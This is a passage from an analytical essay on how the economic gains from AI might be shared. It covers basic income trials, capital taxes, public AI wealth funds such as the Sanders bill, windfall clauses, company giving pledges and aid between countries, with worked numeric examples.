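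These results are good evidence against the fear that most people would stop working if they received a modest payment. Growiec and colleagues also read the wider research as showing improvements in well-being and income security. But recipients in these trials could still earn wages. An American recipient who lost her job could look for another, and the $1,000 supplemented her family's earnings. If wages collapsed, the payment would have to replace them, and it would hardly matter whether it discouraged work because there would be little paid work available.

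Donors also paid for the cash in Kenya and the United States, so neither trial tested a tax. A national programme would have to collect the money from people who might move it abroad, and paying a whole country could raise rents, which paying a thousand scattered people cannot. The Kenyan trial reached entire villages, so it provides the best evidence on local prices and businesses, but those villages still traded with an economy that ran on human labour. No country has yet adopted a permanent universal basic income, and no trial can reproduce the political position of a population that depends on one payment and cannot threaten to strike if the government cuts it.

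### If automation is slow

Full automation may be far off even if AI keeps improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to grow rapidly but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and rearrange its work before a better model changes much. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which would leave the economy in something like partial automation for a long time.

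Growiec and colleagues agree that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and they also blame slow adoption. But they treat full automation as a plausible scenario that governments should prepare for. If it happened, slow adoption would only have delayed the fall in the labour share.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, wages will remain the main tax base for years, and a heavy tax on business use of AI could do harm by raising the price of a tool that increases workers' pay. Help for people between jobs would matter more than a payment to everyone. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes one such plan, Senator Ron Wyden's October bill to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. A tax agency may take as long as a hospital to change how it works,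 which is also a reason to start early on the tax system.

A law can provide for both possibilities by making the tax rate depend on what happens. For example, it could set an extra tax on capital income at half the fall in the labour share since a base year. If the labour share fell by two percentage points, the rate would be 1%. In the owner's country it falls from 64% to 15%, so the rate would be about 24%, almost the same as in the worked example. Unlike a rate tied to unemployment, this rate would rise even if everyone kept a job at lower pay. The labour share would need careful measurement, because it also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and an owner who runs his own company could make it look higher by calling part of his profit a salary.

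## Public and individual ownership of AI companies

A government that pays people out of taxes has to collect those taxes every year, from owners who will lobby to lower them. It could instead give people part ownership of the machines. Suppose the seven nationals in the ten-person world jointly held a claim to half of the owner's extra 260, or 130. Each would receive 18.6 a year, so a worker would go from 10 to 28.6, more than the 20 she earned before AI. The owner, who is one of the seven, would end up with 216.6. The three people abroad would still have 4.

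A 50% tax on the gain would raise the same 130, and like the stake it would grow with the gain. But shareholders also own part of any profit the company keeps, and they may have votes. They share the losses too. If a rival released a better model and the owner's extra income vanished, the stake would pay nothing, while a fixed payment could continue as long as the government had something else to tax.

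### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets and pays them part of the return. People can hold the stakes in personal accounts, or one public fund can hold them for everybody.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund each year. Because companies would pay in shares, the tax would also apply to companies that have no profits yet. Ownership would shift slowly, with a company's original owners still holding about 78% of it after ten years and about half after 27.

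Altman wanted the law to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future distributions. Advocates of universal basic capital often want such a rule, because poor people have urgent reasons to sell. A worker whose stake pays 18.6 a year might accept 60 for it in a month when she can't pay the rent, and the buyer would recover his money in just over three years. After enough such sales, the owner would hold everything again. Russia had this problem in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies and many people quickly sold theirs for cash.

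People who cannot sell their stakes cannot use them to pay for an operation or start a business, and if the company pays no dividends, the stakes give them no money to spend.

### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a half stake in each of the largest American AI companies to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. The bill applies to companies with yearly receipts of more than $200 million from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, or advanced robotics. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, leaving its existing shareholders with half the company. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part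 first.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and estimated that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people.

The fund might not receive the $350 billion. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, because private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not profitable. If they paid dividends worth 1% of their value, each American would get about $200. The bill also lists health care, education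 and housing as uses for the same money, and leaves the split to Congress.

Sanders values the fund's voting power at least as much as its money. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on company boards. Those representatives could place worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The fund would get half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. This fits Sanders's aim of letting the public refuse harmful developments. Critics think it gives seven people far too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission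 with vast influence over economy* describes the commission's influence as likely to extend well beyond the AI sector.

The case for taking the shares without paying rests on the claim that AI is a "public resource", built from the books, songs, code and ideas of many generations. This argument from shared knowledge fits two of the bill's provisions badly. Only people in the United States would receive payments, although people all over the world wrote the material. The bill would also tax a chip maker or a robot maker as heavily as a company that trained its models on other people's novels. Someone who thinks the shareholders acquired their property fairly will call the tax expropriation, and the bill's argument does not really answer that objection in the case of the chip maker.

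Sanders's office describes the tax as a one-time charge, but under the bill's text a company would owe it again whenever it issued new shares, including shares it gives to employees. This could do more damage to investment than the original tax. Suppose a company sells shares to raise 100 for a data centre. It must give the fund a free share for every share it sells, so the fund gets half of any value the data centre adds without paying any of the cost. Private shareholders gain only if the data centre adds more than 200. If the company borrowed the 100 instead, the fund would in effect bear half of the debt, and both the fund and private shareholders would gain from any data centre worth more than 100. The bill would therefore encourage AI companies to borrow, which seems unwise in an industry with such uncertain profits. Congress could fix this by exempting shares that investors buy at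 full market price, though the public's holding would then gradually fall below half.

The initial tax might discourage less investment than its size suggests. In the earlier example, the owner would have built his AI for an extra 60 a year, and taking half of 260 would still leave him 130. But he would have had to know that in advance. For investors who count on one success to pay for many failures, halving the return on that success could make the whole bet a bad one.

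In June, Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders or another member would then have to reintroduce it.

### Alaska and Norway

Sanders's office cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska created its fund from oil revenue 50 years ago, and it sends residents a cheque each year. According to the bill, the cheque was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A family can hardly plan around a payment that falls by 60% in a year. Other American states do not send cheques. Texas and New Mexico spend the money from their funds mainly on education, according to Fortune (2026).

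Norway has the most successful sovereign wealth fund. Established in 1990, it holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Sanders's $7 trillion would come to about $20,600 per American. Norwegians don't receive cheques either, because the government spends part of the return on public services.

The resemblance to an AI fund is limited. Norway controlled the rights to its oil before anyone pumped it, so the state did not have to take the fund's assets from existing shareholders. It then bought small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, partly so that the country would depend less on oil. Sanders's fund would hold enormous stakes in a single industry and never sell them. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) makes a related objection, that AI companies are very different from the industries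 behind these funds.

For workers, though, owning a stake only in AI companies has one advantage over owning a bit of everything, which is that it works like insurance. The stake pays most if AI succeeds, which is when wages are most likely to fall, and least if AI disappoints and people keep their jobs. The insurance fails if AI takes over people's work but competition drives the price of AI so low that AI companies earn little. The gains would then go to their customers and to the owners of scarce land, energy or machines, and a fund like Norway's would capture more of them.

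### Smaller stakes and conditional ones

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, though a smaller one. In 2025 he ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a wealth fund, and his government has since taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several other companies. In June 2026 he spoke of making the public a partner in AI. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, and that Altman had been pressing the idea on the administration for a year.

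OpenAI had already proposed a "public wealth fund" in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the fund would invest in both AI developers and firms that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. Under a version reported in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others would each give 5% of their shares to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Quartz (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and that the deal might require an act of Congress.

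A 5% stake would pay each American little. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth about $147 per American, and a 5% yearly return on it would pay about $7. Sanders's $7 trillion estimate implies that the companies it covers are worth $14 trillion in total. A 5% stake in all of them would pay about $100 per American a year at the same return. The stake could become valuable if the companies grew tenfold or more, but at present valuations it would hardly replace anybody's wages. In October, Cameron still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation, and the administration had not set one up.

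Anthropic treats public ownership as a more distant option. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, governments could fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or capital gains, and that universal capital accounts are another option. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties the company's proposals to the level of unemployment. At around 5%, Anthropic would open existing capital accounts to more people and let them hold investments beyond index funds, which spread money across a whole stock market. The Decoder reports that people would get these accounts at birth. Anthropic mentions sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing only as measures that might be necessary at unprecedented levels of unemployment.

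This order is odd because accounts that start at birth do nothing for a bookkeeper who is 50 now, and even a child born in 2027 will not turn 18 until 2045. A wealth fund could help the bookkeeper, but under Anthropic's plan it would arrive only after mass unemployment, when AI shares would probably cost far more. A trigger based on unemployment, like the one in Casar's bill, also misses falling pay, though Anthropic recommends that governments watch wages and the labour share as well.

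*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a British National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private company create value. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, would build it by expanding the UK's existing Sovereign AI Fund. The state could, for example, offer earlier electricity connections in exchange for shares, since companies such as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033. If a data centre would earn 10 a year, connecting it four years earlier is worth 40 to its owner, who might happily give the public shares worth 20 in return.

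That would not be expropriation. But unless the country builds more grid capacity, moving one company up the queue delays another. The fund would also own only what Britain could bargain for, probably parts of British data centres, while most of the value of AI companies is in American shares. As of August, the plan was one politician's suggestion, not government policy.

### Predistribution

Predistribution means trying to limit inequality by spreading ownership, skills and bargaining power before the gains from AI arrive, while redistribution moves money after inequality has appeared. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that AI policy should put more weight on predistribution.

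Their main reason is that great wealth buys political influence, so the richer AI's owners become, the more easily they will be able to weaken any tax or pledge meant to make them share. Workers would lose power at the same time, because owners who no longer need a large workforce have less reason to compromise with it. Weaker taxes and pledges would then leave the owners with even more wealth and influence. In the ten-person world, waiting until the owner has 328 means trying to tax him when he is most able to resist.

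Some of Huang and Manning's suggestions concern ownership, such as encouraging AI companies to list on stock exchanges. They also suggest sharing computing power between countries, supporting openly published models, and making sure that new systems work in more languages before release. Other suggestions include paying developers to build tools that extend what workers can do and investing in internet access where people lack it. Huang and Manning admit that some of these measures could slow growth. For instance, tax breaks for personal AI assistants might draw effort away from business uses that would raise output faster.

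Buying shares early is also cheaper. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of earning an extra 260 a year and will otherwise earn nothing, and investors pay ten times the yearly gain they expect. The company is worth 260 now, so a tenth of it costs 26. Once everyone knows it has succeeded, the same tenth costs 260. But a government that buys early has a 90% chance of losing its 26. It could spread the risk by buying a small stake in every serious competitor, or avoid the risk entirely by obtaining the shares as a gift, as a tax, or as part of a trade like Byrne's.

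Predistribution cannot fully replace taxes and payments, because shares, training and computing power are worth little to someone too ill to use them or too poor to wait for a return. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

### Open global investment

The national funds all leave out people abroad. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to include at least some of them. One or more private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and almost anyone in the world could buy shares in those companies.

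In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company lists on a stock exchange and sells its first shares widely. The buyers include individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including governments that might otherwise be rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The company can separate control from profit by issuing shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held single-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

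The US government would regulate the company's products and could stop development until the company met safety standards. To win investors' trust, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom suggests backing these promises with laws and treaties, and placing some data centres abroad where the US could not seize them. He also considers a technical lock that would keep the data centres running only while enough countries sent them a signed message. In a version with several companies, the government would not help any one of them get ahead.

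Bostrom's case is largely practical. Company law and property rights already exist and people are used to them, whereas a new international body could take years to set up and might not work. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend those rights. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would also profit from its success, so it would have less reason to sabotage the company or race against it. Much of the arrangement is already in place, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

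He also argues that it would be fairer than nationalisation. He estimates that the Gini coefficient of world share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be 0.96, because the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere would have no stake.

The arithmetic is right, but a lower Gini does not mean the poor own more. The poorer half of the world has so little wealth that it would own almost no AI shares under either arrangement. Compared with equal stakes for Americans, open investment mainly helps fairly well-off people in other countries and hurts poor Americans. The table applies both ideas to the ten-person world. In the last row, the owner holds 87% of the shares, as the richest tenth of American households does now, and the workers hold the rest.

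| Arrangement | Owner | Each worker | Each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 328 | 10 | 4 |
| Public fund owns half, pays the seven nationals | 216.6 | 28.6 | 4 |
| Public fund owns half, pays all ten people | 211 | 23 | 17 |
| Anyone may buy shares | 294 | 15.6 | 4 |

(Seven of the ten people live in the AI company's country, against one in 24 for the United States, so the example makes a national fund look more inclusive than it would be.)

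Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf. So far, wealthy states have been investing. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the state funds of Qatar and Singapore joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, according to a study by Spain's IE University described in *地缘政治变局推动主权基金变身“国家战略引擎”！加速布局AI与半导体* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The same study lists a new fund in Botswana, so middle-income countries may at least try to follow, but very poor countries have little to invest.

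Even people who can afford shares get only a fair return for their risk if the price already reflects a good chance of transformative AI. Bostrom's model offers an opportunity to invest, which is less than the material benefit that the arguments for universal sharing support. The model would help poor people more if someone gave them shares, and Bostrom hopes that charities and organisations with a duty to all humanity will own a significant portion.

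The promises to investors that Bostrom proposes would also limit what governments can do later. Governments could still collect ordinary taxes on profits and dividends, and Bostrom counts on these taxes to spread the benefits further. But a country that had promised no confiscation could not then pass the Sanders bill. A government that wants both could take its stake first and make the promise afterwards, though investors who had just lost half their shares might not believe it.

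### The state as shareholder and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company earns money from the company it is supposed to regulate. If a safety rule cuts the company's profits, a government with half the shares bears half the loss. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict over the proposed stake. Zuckerman suspects that a fund might serve mainly to shield AI companies from regulation and competition.

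A 50% tax on profits would cost the government the same 5, so any state that relies on AI revenue has this problem. Ownership makes it worse when the state holds shares in some companies and not others, because the state then gains by favouring its own. Holding equal stakes in all the competitors could reduce that temptation, but the state would still profit from lenient regulation of the whole industry. To limit this conflict, the Sanders bill would bar commissioners from owning AI shares, require the fund's votes to be published, and direct the commission to promote safety and fair competition. Voters would still have a personal reason to oppose any rule that made their cheques smaller.

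What the state can lose depends on how it gets its shares. Under the Sanders bill or a donation from OpenAI, it pays nothing, so it cannot overpay. Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would lose none of its own money, but if the fund fell by half, the payment would drop from about $1,030 to about $515, and families who had come to rely on it would feel the loss.

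A government that buys shares takes a larger risk. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow the money, and Zuckerman reports that economists on both left and right have warned against this. If it borrowed $100 to buy AI shares and their price halved, taxpayers would owe $100 for shares worth $50. AI shares could well be overpriced. Seven technology companies that have invested heavily in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest companies on American stock exchanges, up from just over a fifth in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are preparing to sell shares to the public, have struggled to make a profit.

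Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports the related objection that a public stake in companies with such losses is really a bailout. The objection has force if the state buys new shares, because its money goes to the company, but it is much weaker if the company hands over shares for free. The Sanders bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress could still rescue one with other money, and it would face far more pressure to do so if every household were a part-owner.

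## Company promises to give away profits

An AI company can also commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large, without waiting for a government to tax it. This commitment is called a windfall clause. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and five colleagues set the threshold at annual profits of around 1% of world output, and they found no company in history that had earned that much. The money could go to people anywhere, so the clause could help the three people abroad whom the national funds leave out.

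### Signing before anyone has won

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI companies to sign while enormous profits still look unlikely, because the promise then costs little. A company that already expects such profits has a strong reason to keep them. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the cost of signing at $649 million, after discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in cash.

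The promise benefits the company straight away. Customers may think better of it, researchers may accept lower pay from an employer they respect, and governments have less reason to seize its assets. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it worried about nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want anyone to notice how big the profits were.

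The cost of signing rises quickly as success becomes more likely. If a company gave itself a 20% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year starting ten years from now, the promise would cost it about $414 billion today. Investors already value the leading AI companies as if very large profits were a real possibility, so signing may no longer be nearly free.

### What a company would pay

The payment depends on a company's yearly profit before income tax, measured as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. The suggested rates work like tax brackets. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration.

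| Yearly profit, as a share of world output | Payment, as a share of world output | Payment, as a share of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18% |
| 50% | 21.809% | 44% |

Huang and Manning, who prefer predistribution, object that a company whose profits equal 10% of world output would give away only about 1.81% of those profits. They are mistaken, because the company would give away about 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits.

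Huang and Manning's stronger objection is that the clause does almost nothing until one company is already extraordinarily powerful, and governments might not let a company become that powerful. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world output, and the government broke it up. They expect governments to take similar action against an AI company before it owes much.

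The payment also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. Suppose all of the owner's 328 in the ten-person world is company profit, and the payments go to the poorest people first.

| Equal companies sharing the 328 | Profit of each, as a share of world output | Total paid | Lowest income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 151 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 8.2% | 58 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 0.82% | 2.9 | 5.0 |

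In every row, shareholders as a group earn 328 before paying, but with a hundred companies they give away less than 1% of it. A clause that set the rate by the signatories' combined profits would avoid this problem.

### Whether directors may give the money away

Company directors must act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors and accept that donations can benefit a company by creating goodwill, but the gift has to be "reasonable". To judge this, they use as a guide the federal tax rule that limits a company's deduction for gifts to 10% of its taxable income. In one case, the court approved a museum gift that one side valued at 15% to 17% of the company's net income.

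A payment of 44% of profits would go far beyond that. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. Courts already treat stock options this way. In 2005, the year investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That pay would have been absurd if anyone had known the outcome, but it was probably reasonable given the options' value at the time. Shareholders would also have only three years from the signing to bring a challenge.

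No court has ruled on a windfall clause, and the legal argument that directors may sign one gets weaker as the profits get closer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach the directors' duties if a windfall were imminent. If a company waits until it is clearly winning, its shareholders might therefore be able to block the promise, even if its directors still want to make it.

### A model of the race

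A windfall clause might also make AI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to an earlier model of companies racing to build transformative AI. Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

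Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a company, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing company gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second company. In a close race the leader cuts corners, because it would otherwise lose. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 40%.

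Now suppose the winner has to give away a share τ of its prize. The companies like a donation less than keeping the money, and d measures how much less, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Losing hurts less than before, because the winner keeps less and part of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values to some degree. In the formula for safety, e shrinks to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

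The table continues the example with d at 0.3.

| Share pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both companies gain from the clause, even though one of them has to pay. Bova and colleagues assume that the promise takes effect only if every competitor joins, to stop a company from holding back while its rivals sign. They find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or they are closer together. But a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway can only lose by signing.

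The companies could also sign before they know who is ahead. In a typical race between two companies, each would then be willing to promise the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4.

These results require much larger pledges than the suggested rates would produce. Under those rates, a winner with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away 10% of them, which in the example raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 43%. Every serious competitor would also have to sign, including companies in rival countries. The results also depend on the prize being something a company can divide and give away. A company that mainly wants to be first, or to hold power, would race just as hard after promising its profits to charity.

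Bova and colleagues also conclude that the promise is credible, because companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. But this reasoning applies only during the race. In the example with a 50% pledge, a company that has won safely gets 0.85 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything. It has the most reason to break its promise at this point, because it no longer needs the promise to make its rivals careful.

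### Getting out of the promise

A winner might try to avoid sharing its profits by moving them into a subsidiary that never signed, paying them out as dividends, or selling its AI to a company with no such obligation. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to each possibility. The contract can cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries. The law already prevents a company from paying its shareholders with money it needs for its debts. If the company sold its AI, the sale price would count as profit, and the company would owe a share of it.

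O'Keefe and colleagues also think courts would enforce the clause. It could be an ordinary contract with the organisation that distributes the money, and American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the donor gets nothing back. It is less certain that a court could make one of the most powerful organisations in the world pay. They suggest giving the recipients shares in the company, making the company pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. The last idea has a weakness, since the recipients would depend on the company they were suing to provide the AI.

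Investors might also prefer a rival that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay in shares instead of cash and keep the right to sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. That would protect new investors but leave less for the people the clause is meant to help.

### Who would choose the beneficiaries

A tax leaves the spending to a government, which voters can remove. If a company chooses where its donations go, it gains influence over hospitals and schools in countries whose citizens have no say in its choices. O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep this decision away from the company, although they would allow it some influence to get it to sign. One of their designs is a fund run by experts from several countries, who could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. Another is a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal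 beneficiary.

The experts could probably do more good with each dollar, since the charity evaluator GiveWell has rated malaria prevention and some other health programmes above cash payments. The trust would give people a claim of their own instead of making them depend on what experts decide to fund. But equal payments would give as much to the owner as to someone living on 4.

An organisation called the Windfall Trust has since taken up the idea. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a plan for assets that belong to all of humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people, so that the lowest income in the world rises steadily. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the aim as a worldwide safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

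The Windfall Trust's recent publications are mostly about what governments could do. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for officials who have no plan for a large economic disruption. The ideas range from retraining workers to universal basic capital, according to IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas*. A worldwide trust would still need companies or governments to fund it.

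### What companies have promised so far

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company.

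Suppose an early investment grows a thousandfold. The nonprofit would have received 90% of the proceeds under the old limit, compared with 26% under an ordinary stake. If the investment grows only fiftyfold, the nonprofit would have received nothing from it under the limit, but would still receive 26% under the stake. The stake is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse if it is extremely successful, which is when a windfall clause is meant to apply. The limit was binding until it was removed, but the people it was supposed to benefit had no vote on whether to keep it.

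Anthropic has made several promises, some more binding than others. It has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued that stake at about $74 billion in late November. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% of a set baseline. This resembles a windfall clause paid in shares, except that the board can choose to add nothing. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not announced when it will start giving money away.

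Employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds one or three shares for each one they pledge. Many of these shares may go to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for spending the money. Employees cannot take back shares they have put into such a fund, but a charity could wait years to receive anything.

The largest promise is also the weakest. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, and the company repeated the pledge in the October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. At the initial public offering price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion. But Canelakes reports that the company describes the pledges in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could sue a founder for withdrawing one. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Sataua (2026) writes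 in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they could also give through their own foundations.

The founders' control of the company rests on firmer rules. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Each founder keeps a say over how the special share votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those ordinary shares without losing any say over that vote.

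## Sharing the gains between countries

Few governments have much of an AI industry within their power to tax. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies the United States and China as the main countries building the most advanced systems, and notes that these two control far more computing power than any other country. If each country shares its AI profits only among its own citizens, most people in the world will get none of them.

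### How poor countries could lose income

In the ten-person world, the people abroad neither gain nor lose anything from AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that poor countries in the real world could end up poorer than before. Many have grown by exporting goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make, such as clothing. If machines can do the same work for less, these countries lose that advantage.

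In their model, rich countries combine labour-intensive goods from poor countries with capital:

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

Y is world output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α, which increases output but reduces labour's share of it. Suppose there are two units of capital for each unit of labour, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.6. World output grows by 15%, but the pay for a unit of labour falls by 23%. A country that sells only labour loses 23% of its income, so income per person abroad would fall from 4 to about 3.1. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the same change in α would raise pay by about 6%, because output would grow much more.

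The loss may be temporary. Higher returns encourage owners to build more capital, which pushes pay back up, and if capital and labour are the only inputs, workers eventually end up better off. But if production also needs land or minerals, their owners can capture the gains and workers can lose permanently. Countries that export natural resources face a similar danger, since AI that saves fuel would help the climate but hurt oil exporters. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may have moved far enough beyond cheap labour to gain from AI. They stress how uncertain all of this is.

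Within one country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. No institution can do that across borders, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would have the political will to do it. One of their remedies is a global tax system that lets each country tax digital transactions within its borders. This would give poor countries their own revenue, but not much while their people can afford to spend so little. If each of the three people abroad spent 1 a year on the owner's AI, a 20% tax would raise 0.6 in total.

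### Sharing money

AI companies could give away part of their profits, or governments could tax those profits and spend more on foreign aid. Either way, people need some way to receive the money, such as a mobile payment account or a government that will pass it on honestly. Dennis and colleagues note that paying individuals directly lets outsiders decide who gets what inside another country, while paying governments risks political interference.

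Sharing money raises fewer security worries than sharing AI itself, although a government could spend the money on weapons. The main obstacle is unwillingness to pay. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, gave more than that. In the ten-person world, 0.7% of the richer country's income is 2.7, which would lift each person abroad from 4 to 4.9. Paying each of them 13 would cost 39, or 10% of national income, which is about 14 times the UN target.

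### Sharing AI and computing power

Companies could charge less in poor countries or let anyone download their models, and governments could subsidise access. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Netflix already varies its prices by country, but an AI company that did so would have to stop customers in richer countries from disguising their location. Dennis and colleagues accept that markets may provide much of this access without help, since free versions exist and the cost of running a given model has been falling quickly.

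Markets have been slower to supply what people need to use AI, such as electricity, a device and an internet connection. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. One study of the region found that 47% of city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents.

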